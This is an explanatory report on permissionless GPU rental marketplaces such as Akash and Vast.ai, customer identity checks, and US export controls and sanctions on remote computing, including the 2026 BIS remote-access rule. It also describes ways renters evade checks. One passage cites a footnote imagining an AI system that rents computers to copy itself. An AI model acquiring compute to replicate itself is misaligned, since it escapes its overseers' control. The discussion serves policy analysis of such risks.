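# Permissionless GPU marketplaces and the limits of customer checks and export controls on computing power

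## How GPU marketplaces work and who is supposed to check the customer

A GPU marketplace is an online market where owners of graphics processing units (GPUs) rent them out, usually by the hour, to people who use them over the internet. A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI developers now use them to train and run models. Nvidia's H100 is a common GPU in data centres. People usually rent GPUs from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which owns its chips and signs up its own customers. A marketplace instead matches a host, the person or firm that owns the GPU, with a renter, who pays for time on it. Low prices are much of the appeal. Akash Network, one such marketplace, advertises H100s at $1.33 an hour and lists the AWS price as $3.93.

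The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and a number of other countries, and it forbids Americans to do business with the people and places under its sanctions. Both kinds of rules work only if somebody between the chip and the user knows who the user is and can turn that user away. Some marketplaces identify renters only by a crypto wallet or an email address, and it is not obvious who could check and refuse them there. Whether barred buyers can use these marketplaces to get GPU time that a regulated cloud would refuse them, and enough of it to matter for the most advanced AI, depends first on how a rental works.

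### A rental on Akash

Akash is a permissionless marketplace, meaning anyone can rent or offer GPUs through its software without an operator's approval. It opened in 2020 and added GPUs in 2023, according to Moore's Linux conference talk, *Akash Network*. The code is open source, and holders of a crypto token, AKT, vote on how the network develops. Overclock Labs, which created Akash, remains the largest contributor. Akash records orders, bids and leases on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in sync. Akash (2026) announced on 2 November 2026 that it will migrate to another blockchain, Solana, so some details below may change.

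A renter first needs a wallet, a program that holds a secret key and signs transactions with it. Other users see only the wallet's address, a string of characters. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the wallet needs about 5 ACT, a credit pegged to the US dollar, plus a small transaction fee in AKT. A renter can buy ACT by card on the Akash Console website. Using crypto takes longer, and Moore's instructions are to install a wallet, fund it with a coin called ATOM, move the ATOM to an exchange called Osmosis, swap it for AKT and withdraw the AKT to the wallet. Funding the wallet is the one step at which an ordinary financial company may block the renter, since a card issuer can decline the card and an exchange that sells ATOM for dollars can refuse the buyer. Someone who already holds crypto may not have to deal with either company.

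Next the renter writes a short file that lists the containers to run (a container is a program packaged with everything it needs), the hardware, the maximum price and any location preferences. The file does not include the renter's name. When the renter signs and submits the order, it goes on the blockchain and the deposit moves into escrow, an account from which the software pays the host. The order stays open for about five minutes, and the steps Akash publishes do not include anyone reviewing it.

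Hosts then bid in a reverse auction, in practice through software. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* describes a program that monitors the blockchain for new orders, compares each with the host's advertised features and free hardware, sets a price by a formula or script and submits a bid. Most bids arrive within 30 seconds to two minutes, which leaves no time for a person to check the customer.

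A host can still refuse customers. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024), a draft proposal for the network, describes how a host can keep a whitelist of wallets and bid only on their orders. The whitelist covers all of a host's machines or none, and the host has to set it up by hand after talking to the renter. Akash's developers discuss it as a clumsy way to reserve capacity for a favoured customer. It would also serve as a customer check, but the host would lose business from renters it doesn't know, which the market exists to bring.

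Once the renter accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease between the two wallets. The renter then sends the full job description to the host over an encrypted connection outside the blockchain. According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, this description includes the specifications of every service, the settings and any passwords needed to fetch private containers. The host's machine downloads the containers and starts them, typically within a minute. The host now knows more about the job than anyone except the renter, but still has only a wallet address to identify the renter.

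Escrow pays the host each time a block is added to the ledger, about every six seconds. A bid of 0.01 ACT per block comes to 6 ACT an hour, or roughly $6, so a 5 ACT deposit lasts 50 minutes. The lease ends when the renter or host closes it or the money runs out, and any unspent deposit goes back to the renter's wallet. Akash describes closure by the host as rare, but the option gives the host a second chance to refuse a renter.

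The vetting that does exist helps renters check hosts. Some hosts have passed security audits, and a renter can limit an order to those hosts, check their location and look up their uptime record. Hosts get no comparable information about renters. Hosts also aren't necessarily businesses with compliance departments. In February, Akash (2026) opened early access to Homenode, which lets a private person rent out a single home computer with a high-end gaming GPU.

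### The same rental through a company

Vast.ai is a marketplace run by a single company, which holds the accounts, takes the payments and can refuse a customer. Its hosts range from hobbyists to large data centres. The renter opens an account, confirms an email address and adds at least $5 of credit by card or through a crypto payment company. The renter then filters a list of machines by GPU type and price and clicks to rent one. The machine stops when the credit reaches zero.

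The customer's contract is with Vast.ai Inc., not the host, according to the company's *Data Processing Agreement*. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Vast.ai*, their review of the service, that the company discloses a host's country but not the host's name. Their first test machine was in Czechia, and they had to look up its internet address to guess who ran it.

Vast.ai may not learn much more about a renter from an email address and a crypto payment than an Akash host learns from a wallet address. But the company can demand a passport before opening an account, and it can close an account at any stage. Vast.ai and its competitors differ in how far they use these powers.

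An ordinary cloud company owns the machines it rents out, so it makes every decision about the customer itself. Its checks can be modest. Exoscale, a cloud provider, has clients click to certify in its *End User Certificate GPU* that they will comply with US export rules. It records the click, may ask for more evidence and may cut off service if a licence appears necessary. GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* (2026) has customers declare that they are not located in a sanctioned territory or owned by the government of one. Jetstream2, a cloud for researchers, blocks internet addresses from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea.

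A regulated cloud does not automatically know its customers well. Clicking a box or accepting a clause in the terms is only an unverified statement by the renter, and a user can get around an IP address block by routing traffic through another country. But the cloud provider does have a customer with a legal name, staff who can ask follow-up questions, and control of the hardware if the answers are unsatisfactory.

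| Step | Who could refuse on Akash | Who could refuse on Vast.ai | Who could refuse on an ordinary cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Nobody for a wallet; the website's operator on the card route | Vast.ai | The cloud company |
| Paying | The card issuer, or the exchange that sells the coins | Vast.ai, the card issuer or the crypto payment company | The cloud company, the card issuer or the bank |
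| Getting a machine | Each host, for its own machines only | Vast.ai | The cloud company |
| Running the job | The host, by closing the lease | Vast.ai, or the host by unplugging the machine | The cloud company |

### Pseudonymous, permissionless, cross-border

Descriptions of these markets often conflate three properties. A market is pseudonymous if renters appear under a label, such as a wallet address, that does not by itself reveal who they are. It is permissionless if nobody can bar a renter from the entire market. It is cross-border if the renter and host can be in different countries.

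A rental on Akash is permissionless, pseudonymous and cross-border when a renter abroad pays in crypto. If the same renter pays by card, the network is still permissionless, but the card company has a name on record. Someone who joins Vast.ai with a throwaway email address and pays in crypto may be just as pseudonymous, although that market is not permissionless. A cloud company that lets a verified firm in Brazil use chips in Ireland is running a cross-border service that is neither permissionless nor pseudonymous. A renter in California who picks an Akash host in San Jose has made a domestic deal on a permissionless market.

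A permissionless market is open to any wallet, but no particular host is obliged to bid. The slogans "No gatekeepers", from Moore's slides, and "No de-platforming", from Akash's home page, are therefore true of the ledger but not necessarily of each host. Customers are also pseudonymous rather than fully anonymous. Moore points out that the ledger permanently and publicly records every bid, price and hardware promise, so anyone can trace the rentals made by one wallet.

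Requiring renters to show a passport would address pseudonymity, but a permissionless market would still need someone to check the passport and act on it.

### What a customer check consists of

Know-your-customer (KYC) is the banking term for establishing who a customer is, and it has spread to cloud computing. It covers several tasks that are easily mistaken for one. Suppose a small firm in Singapore, wholly owned by a Shenzhen company that appears on no government list, wants to rent fifty GPUs.

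Identification means collecting the firm's name, address and contact person. Verification means checking those details against something the firm did not write, such as a company register or the contact's passport. List screening compares the verified names with official lists. The main American lists are the Commerce Department's Entity List, which covers foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, and the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, whom Americans may not deal with. The Singapore firm passes all three steps without lying.

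The trouble arises only with beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Under the new US rule on remote access to chips, a firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. Sanctions law also takes ownership into account. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes a Treasury 50 percent rule that extends restrictions on a listed party to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, a 2024 proposal for US sellers of raw computing power, accordingly defines the foreign customer, the foreign beneficial owner and the foreign reseller separately.

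The last part is monitoring what happens after the sale. This matters more for computing than for most goods because an account holder can share a password in seconds without moving the chips. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, on licences for certain chip exports to China, requires the recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

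A single cloud company can do all five jobs, but on Akash the information is split between the exchange and the host. An exchange may have identified, verified and screened the person who bought the coins, but it had no reason to ask about GPUs. The host can inspect the container but has no name to screen. After the rental is over, an investigator with access to the exchange's records could follow the public ledger to link the buyer to the rental, which may help a prosecution.

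### Export controls and sanctions

These checks are meant to enforce two bodies of law, export controls and sanctions. For export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and uses. For sanctions, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, prohibits dealings with listed people and with certain territories, regardless of how advanced the goods are. An American who rents a ten-year-old graphics card to a man on OFAC's list therefore has a sanctions problem but probably no export-control problem. Shipping an H100 to an unlisted start-up in Shanghai creates an export-control problem instead, and probably no sanctions problem.

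The distinction between export controls and sanctions is not always clear, since the Entity List is part of export control but names companies, as sanctions do. Some computing providers still separate the two in their own rules. NAISS (2026), which supplies computing to Swedish researchers, has one set of restrictions for dual-use technology and another for EU and Swedish sanctions, and it applies the sanctions to remote access as well as exported results.

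Export control law is written for items, so it does not easily cover remote access, which is the use of a chip over a network while the chip stays where it is. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside export control because the provider ships nothing to the user. Since 19 November 2026, the remote-access rule has brought large amounts of remote computing capacity under export control.

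### Two units: TPP and FLOP

BIS defines what counts as large using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about the same for either length.

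The remote-access rule applies when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000, which is about 758 H100s by this arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750.

TPP measures speed. The size of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. (FLOPS usually means operations per second.) If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, an assumed figure that varies with the job, it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A thousand H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A hundred would need most of a year, provided that the renter could keep them working together for that long.

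A limit in TPP therefore caps how fast a renter can compute, but not for how long. A renter could keep 700 H100s for a weekend or a year and stay under the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

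## Three views of the gap

People disagree about what customer checks are for, and so about how much it matters that an unidentified renter can get GPU time. Some want every seller of controlled computing power to know its renter. Others would check only the few customers who rent enough to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). Some sellers think access should not depend on who or where the renter is. Most of these arguments predate the remote-access rule, and the arguments for checks concern cloud companies that sign contracts and send invoices. Applying these arguments to a marketplace like Akash is an inference that is weak in places.

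### Every seller should know its renter

The case for checking everyone starts from the fact that rented computing power does the same work as a shipped chip. On 20 February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in support of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled chips (ARI 2026). "Physical possession of advanced chips is no longer required to leverage their capabilities," they wrote. Their main example is Tencent, a Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They cite a Barron's report that Tencent secured the use of 15,000 Blackwells through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), if Chinese users can reach the equivalent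 of 670,000 H100s remotely, as reports suggest, that would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

The signatories also argue that a commercial customer can matter as much as a military one. They cite a review of thousands of the Chinese army's AI contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. A seller that turned away only known military contractors would miss many of the companies that worry the signatories.

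The last premise is that buyers go wherever the rules are loosest. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) reports that Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Lawler meant cloud rental in general, but others apply the same reasoning to particular sellers. IAPS objects that the Senate bill covers only providers of raw computing power, since a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software tools. Tan expects that a rule for foreign data centres alone would send Chinese firms to American ones. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen call customer identification "an important step". But the full comment, published by CSET (2024), their research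 centre at Georgetown University, includes a warning that reporting duties on US providers alone may drive AI developers, honest or not, to foreign ones.

Such a buyer seems likely to turn next to a marketplace that requires only a wallet. Neither ARI nor IAPS draws that conclusion or mentions marketplaces, and their evidence doesn't fit marketplaces well. Tan points out that the big Chinese rentals were not secret and that US law allowed them at the time. Better identity checks would not have stopped Tencent, since no rule required Datasection to refuse it.

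With the remote-access rule, BIS wanted to ensure that its chip restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", according to a press release quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data centre now needs a licence to provide a large amount of computing power to a restricted company, so a company that used to rent openly has a reason to hide. But a company accustomed to renting 15,000 chips at a time may still find little of use on a marketplace.

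### Only large rentals matter

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would exempt most renters from customer checks. They argue that a model's abilities typically grow with the computing power used to train it, so the greatest risks will come from a handful of very large customers. They are not worried about a Chinese company using a few advanced chips, because the computing power already in China could provide the same benefit.

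Their scheme starts with a threshold in FLOP. They suggested setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023, and reviewing it regularly as training methods improve. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS that December, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in a presidential order on AI from that October. They estimated that reaching it would take a customer at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million.

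Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s and runs them at 40 percent of their peak. The provider charges by the chip-hour, so it can convert the hours billed into FLOP. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after about 147 and 235 days. At 100 percent, around day 294, the provider would have to cut the customer off unless the customer had already passed the identity check. If a contract specifies a large enough total from the start, the provider would do the check then.

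For the check, the provider collects proof of incorporation and the names of directors, key staff and beneficial owners, including anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company. It verifies these against government registries, asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and keeps records. Afterwards it watches for changes in chip-hours and in how the GPUs are networked, but doesn't look at the customer's code or data.

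The provider also compares the customer with a government description of high-risk customers and reports any match to the government. Warning signs include:

- a place on the Entity List or the Treasury's sanctions list;
- directors or owners with strong ties to a country of concern;
- money of unclear origin;
- a request for far more computing than leading models need.

Reporting a customer would not by itself end its access. Egan and Heim would require a licence only for sales above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, although officials could order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the scheme's rules. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and impose substantial fines. Egan and Heim note that few American banks complied with their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

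Egan and Heim reject a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access. The United States cannot recall a chip once it has shipped, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. But a cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip, so officials can wait for evidence of danger and then act quickly. Egan and Heim also think a ban would be hard to enforce, take business from American cloud companies, and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere. In their December comment, they added that American developers were on track to build the next generation of models first, which would give Washington an early view of the risks and time to tighten the rules.

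All of this requires the provider to total each customer's use. Cloud companies can do this easily because they need the same figures for billing. Large customers also stand out. In 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

The obvious way to avoid customer checks is to split a job among several providers, as bank customers have split transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists share, though competition law may restrict this. They also suggest that providers report every six months how much computing power each region rents, so that officials could spot a jump in smaller Chinese rentals.

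They wrote this for cloud companies, and it only partly applies to marketplaces. Vast.ai takes every payment and can total each account's use, though one person might have several accounts. On Akash, anyone can add up a wallet's leases from the public ledger, but a renter can spread the work over several wallets, and no company has a customer record that connects them.

Egan and Heim stop short of calling small rentals harmless. They accept that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, but leave those concerns to other safeguards. They also suggest "light touch" checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence only for the largest. A footnote raises the possibility of an AI system that rents computers to copy itself. Such a system might well start with a small rental. The footnote proposes that providers make sure each customer is a legitimate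 legal entity.

BIS has since adopted a threshold, but a far lower one. Its limit is roughly 758 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the limit applies both to single data centres and to linked ones taken together, which covers some cases of splitting computing power across sites.

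Tan describes a rental that falls between the two thresholds. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune, or adapt, an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Even if a Blackwell were no faster than an H100, the rental would have been about three times the BIS limit.

### Access should not depend on identity or jurisdiction

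The most direct case against controls is Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026), an 18 February blog post from a network that rents out other people's GPUs and accepts its own crypto token. Aethir argues that AI developers need a steady supply of GPUs, and that export controls and political disputes make it unreliable. It says this especially affects small companies, which then delay products or settle for smaller models. In Aethir's view, large cloud companies add to the problem by exposing their customers to one country's rules.

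Aethir claims about 440,000 GPU containers from independent owners in 94 countries, and lists "No dependency on a single country or regulator" among the advantages. It says this geographic spread lets it "circumvent GPU export controls" by connecting customers to the nearest available GPUs. It promises access to high-end chips regardless of the customer's location, and says in the same post that it remains "compliant with local regulations".

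Those two claims were easier to reconcile in February than they are now. A host could obey its own country's law while renting to a customer in a country that could not import the same chip. Under BIS's earlier advice on computing services, Aethir could argue that it was getting around the controls without breaking them. Since 19 November, the US licence requirement has applied to chips in data centres, including, according to WilmerHale, those of companies outside the United States. Above the BIS threshold, a network that serves restricted companies can no longer avoid the rule by moving the work to another country. Below it, Aethir's reading of export control may still hold, but sanctions apply to rentals of any size.

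Aethir's post is marketing aimed at businesses, but it reflects a reasonable worry. A start-up in a country on good terms with the United States could still lose its supply of computing power when Washington changes a rule, so it might sensibly want a supplier elsewhere. That worry justifies having suppliers in many countries, but not letting renters stay anonymous. Aethir doesn't argue for anonymity, though Akash's slogan "No gatekeepers" comes closer to doing so. Civil-liberties groups and the cloud industry make more careful objections to collecting identities, and several of these objectors support the government's aims.

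### The price of identity checks

Many of these objections are responses to the cloud identification rule, the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department received 522 comments on the proposal, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supports the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but objects to making providers tell the department about foreign customers who train certain large AI models. CDT argues that this would violate the Stored Communications Act, under which the government needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain such records. Egan and Heim's scheme could run into the same problem, since it also has providers report customers to the government.

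CDT also worries that the stored data would attract hackers. A provider would keep a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and a record of each access for two years after the account closed or was last used. Americans would have to hand over documents too. A driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence, so many customers would have to show a passport or green card. CDT says a leak could hurt journalists and dissidents, and wants providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. GNI (2024), the Global Network Initiative, also raised concerns about collecting user data. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that the department had no authority to make providers collect data on dealings between Americans.

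The commenters' cost estimates are ten or more times the department's. The department estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 per review, and one of its members estimated that a small provider would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The bank figures are probably too high for this purpose, since those reviews took 31 to 210 days and a passport check takes much less work.

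Even $39 is a lot for a marketplace, though, since it is nearly eight times the $5 minimum credit on Vast.ai and would buy about 29 hours on an H100 at Akash's advertised price. A check could cost more than some small renters will ever spend. Egan and Heim avoid most of this expense and intrusion on privacy by reserving full checks for a few very large customers.

The checks might also fail. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, predicts in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that malicious customers "will lie and cheat". They can use stolen cards, set up shell companies, buy already verified accounts or stay just below any threshold. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee, which found that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse and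 warned that the trade in stolen identities would grow.

These objections apply most strongly to hackers, the rule's main target, who may need only a few servers for a short time. A stolen passport could also get someone a few GPUs on a marketplace. Using one to rent thousands of GPUs for months would be much harder, because an order that expensive usually involves the provider's sales staff. The evidence that checks fail is therefore a stronger argument against checking every customer than against checking the largest ones.

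### The argument for leaving cloud access open

American self-interest can also be a reason to favour open access. Writing for Carnegie, Tan sets out this case, though he expects the United States will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it continues to limit China's access to frontier AI.

The commercial argument is that rentals to Chinese customers bring revenue to American companies and keep developers using American technology. Strict checks could drive data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese chips. Supporters of controls reply that cheap access to American chips helps Chinese AI companies take business from American ones.

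A second reason is leverage. The United States can threaten to cut off access, but it can carry out the threat only once, and doing so may speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered an expansion of US export controls with restrictions on rare earths. Tan puts China's share of world magnet manufacturing at 93 percent.

The third reason is that US intelligence agencies may learn what Chinese developers can do if those developers train models on American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so.

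Washington may already have little visibility into the rentals that Tan describes. He suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because the United States can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. Anonymous renters are even harder to monitor. An agency watching Akash's ledger cannot tell whether a wallet belongs to a Shanghai laboratory or a student in Ohio, and the host may be in a country where American surveillance law gives no power to demand records. Tracing the renter through an exchange or a careless login takes luck and detective work, whereas a cloud company can look up a verified customer's account.

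The leverage argument has a similar problem, since Washington cannot credibly threaten to cut off a buyer whom nobody can identify or exclude from the whole market. The revenue argument avoids this problem because chip makers still profit from GPUs that end up on marketplaces, even if American cloud companies do not get the rental income. Tan's case for openness therefore applies mostly to Chinese customers whose identity the provider knows. That brings it close to the position of Egan and Heim, who want providers to identify large customers but would refuse few of them.

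### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy people who rent computers should have, but much of it depends on facts that someone could find out.

The most important question is how many GPUs an unvetted renter can gather and whether those GPUs can work together on one job. If the answer is a few dozen scattered machines, Egan and Heim's reasoning gives little cause to worry about frontier training on marketplaces. If it is thousands in one place for months, Egan and Heim have as much reason as ARI to want the renter's name. A related question is how much harm someone can do with fewer GPUs. If a hundred were enough to do serious harm, any threshold set to catch frontier models would miss some dangerous renters, and checks on small renters would be easier to justify.

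Who the customers are also matters. Every Chinese company in ARI's and Tan's examples rented from a cloud provider or data centre, and the examples predate the new rule. Restricted companies may now turn to marketplaces, or may find it easier to set up a shell company and sign an ordinary contract. Some marketplaces may also refuse anonymous renters.

Finally, it is unclear whether anyone could make checks work on a network that no company controls. ARI and IAPS want BIS to have authority over remote access, but that authority would be of little use if nobody could carry out its orders. Egan and Heim's approach requires somebody who can add up a renter's use across many hosts. If neither is possible on Akash, the government would have to act on the hosts, the exchanges or the chip suppliers.

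## Whether US export controls reach rented GPU time

US export controls now reach some rented GPU time. Since 19 November, the operator of a data centre outside the United States has needed a BIS licence to rent out the computing power of more than about 758 H100s to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Someone who rents a few GPUs on a marketplace is far below the limit. It is less clear how the rule applies when a renter combines many small rentals, or when a host cannot tell whether the renter is a restricted company. BIS also spent years telling companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and lawyers question whether it could change that position without a new law.

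### How BIS came to regulate rentals

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control items, meaning commodities, software and technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS's earlier advice was that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR. Under that advice, a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a data centre, but the operator could then rent them out without asking BIS.

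BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November of that year, tightened the limits on sending advanced chips to China. Section 744.23(a)(3) requires a licence to send such chips to any country if they are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. A Chinese company could therefore no longer have the chips delivered to its own subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. But the provision did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review (2026), demand for the chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres sold computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips sent there were probably smuggled on to China, but buyers who could rent them openly had little reason to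 risk smuggling.

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS published the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also added the sale of raw computing power to the list of "red flags", the warning signs that an exporter must look into. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its guidance that month instead told exporters to watch for data centres above 10 megawatts. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 H100s, many more than a typical hobbyist or small firm could offer on a marketplace.

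After the Diffusion Rule ended, the administration attached customer checks to individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes licences for some Middle Eastern countries that came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license certain chips for China and Macau. BIS now considers applications case by case for Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and for chips of similar or lower power. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company may send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given product as it ships for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen remote users, which means BIS regulates remote access in these cases.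 But a licence condition binds only those who receive chips under that licence, so it does not require a German host who bought H100s without needing a licence to screen remote users.

BIS returned to the 2023 provision in May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, it told companies that they still needed licences to supply advanced chips to entities linked to China, and directed them to its procedure for reporting their own violations. A version of the article on Mondaq stresses that the need for a licence depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, not just its physical location. But BIS said that genuine data centre operators who already had the chips could keep using them "until further notice".

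Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which ARI supports. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill was still not law when WilmerHale reviewed its progress on 18 November, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless the Senate acts first. BIS went ahead with the remote-access rule without the bill. Its press release, BIS (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

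### What the remote-access rule requires

The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It requires a licence to export covered chips, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide restricted companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so a chip can need a licence again years after it arrived, even if nobody moves it.

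**Covered chips.** The rule applies to two entries on the BIS control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, along with related items, software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory. Both entries extend beyond data centre products, so they can cover the gaming cards that many marketplace hosts own. In its October 2023 form, 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its intended market. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can perform about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300. The newer RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so both appear to be covered. A restricted company would need about 2,270 RTX 4090s or 1,790 RTX 5090s to pass the rule's aggregate TPP threshold. Weaker gaming cards add nothing to the total, because aggregate TPP includes only covered chips, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets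 Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It is uncertain whether a home computer with one RTX 5090 counts as a "data center".

**The threshold.** National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 of its B300s, exceed the limit. A restricted company can therefore rent fewer chips with each new generation. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. BIS now applies a limit of roughly half that to the computing power restricted companies can use, however many shipments the chips came in.

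**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one service among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the sites don't have to be close together or share a cable.

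**Restricted companies.** Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Iraq. The rule also covers computing power provided indirectly "for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted company or supplies models to it. A Singapore start-up that rents 900 H100s in Germany to train a model for a Shanghai client would therefore be covered. An individual in Shanghai who rents for herself may not be, since the restriction depends on where a company has its headquarters and a person has none.

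In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when someone deliberately avoids learning the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the test is what a supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Before a supplier, even one outside the US, ships chips to a foreign data centre, BIS expects it to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any of the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt.

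**Later holders.** Since 19 November, anyone who passes on covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a prohibited use needs BIS's permission. The notice must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, and the sender must keep a record of the notice. This applies to second-hand chips too, so a hobbyist who buys a used H100 in Poland should learn of the rule from the seller. Hosts who bought earlier may not have received a notice, but the rule also applies to them if they start providing restricted companies with computing power above the threshold.

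**Existing rentals.** A data centre that was already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant", though it seems to mean anything above the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period.

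The one exception covers computing used only by "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The supplier must report these arrangements to BIS. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images or software, so a restricted company cannot rely on it to run a chatbot.

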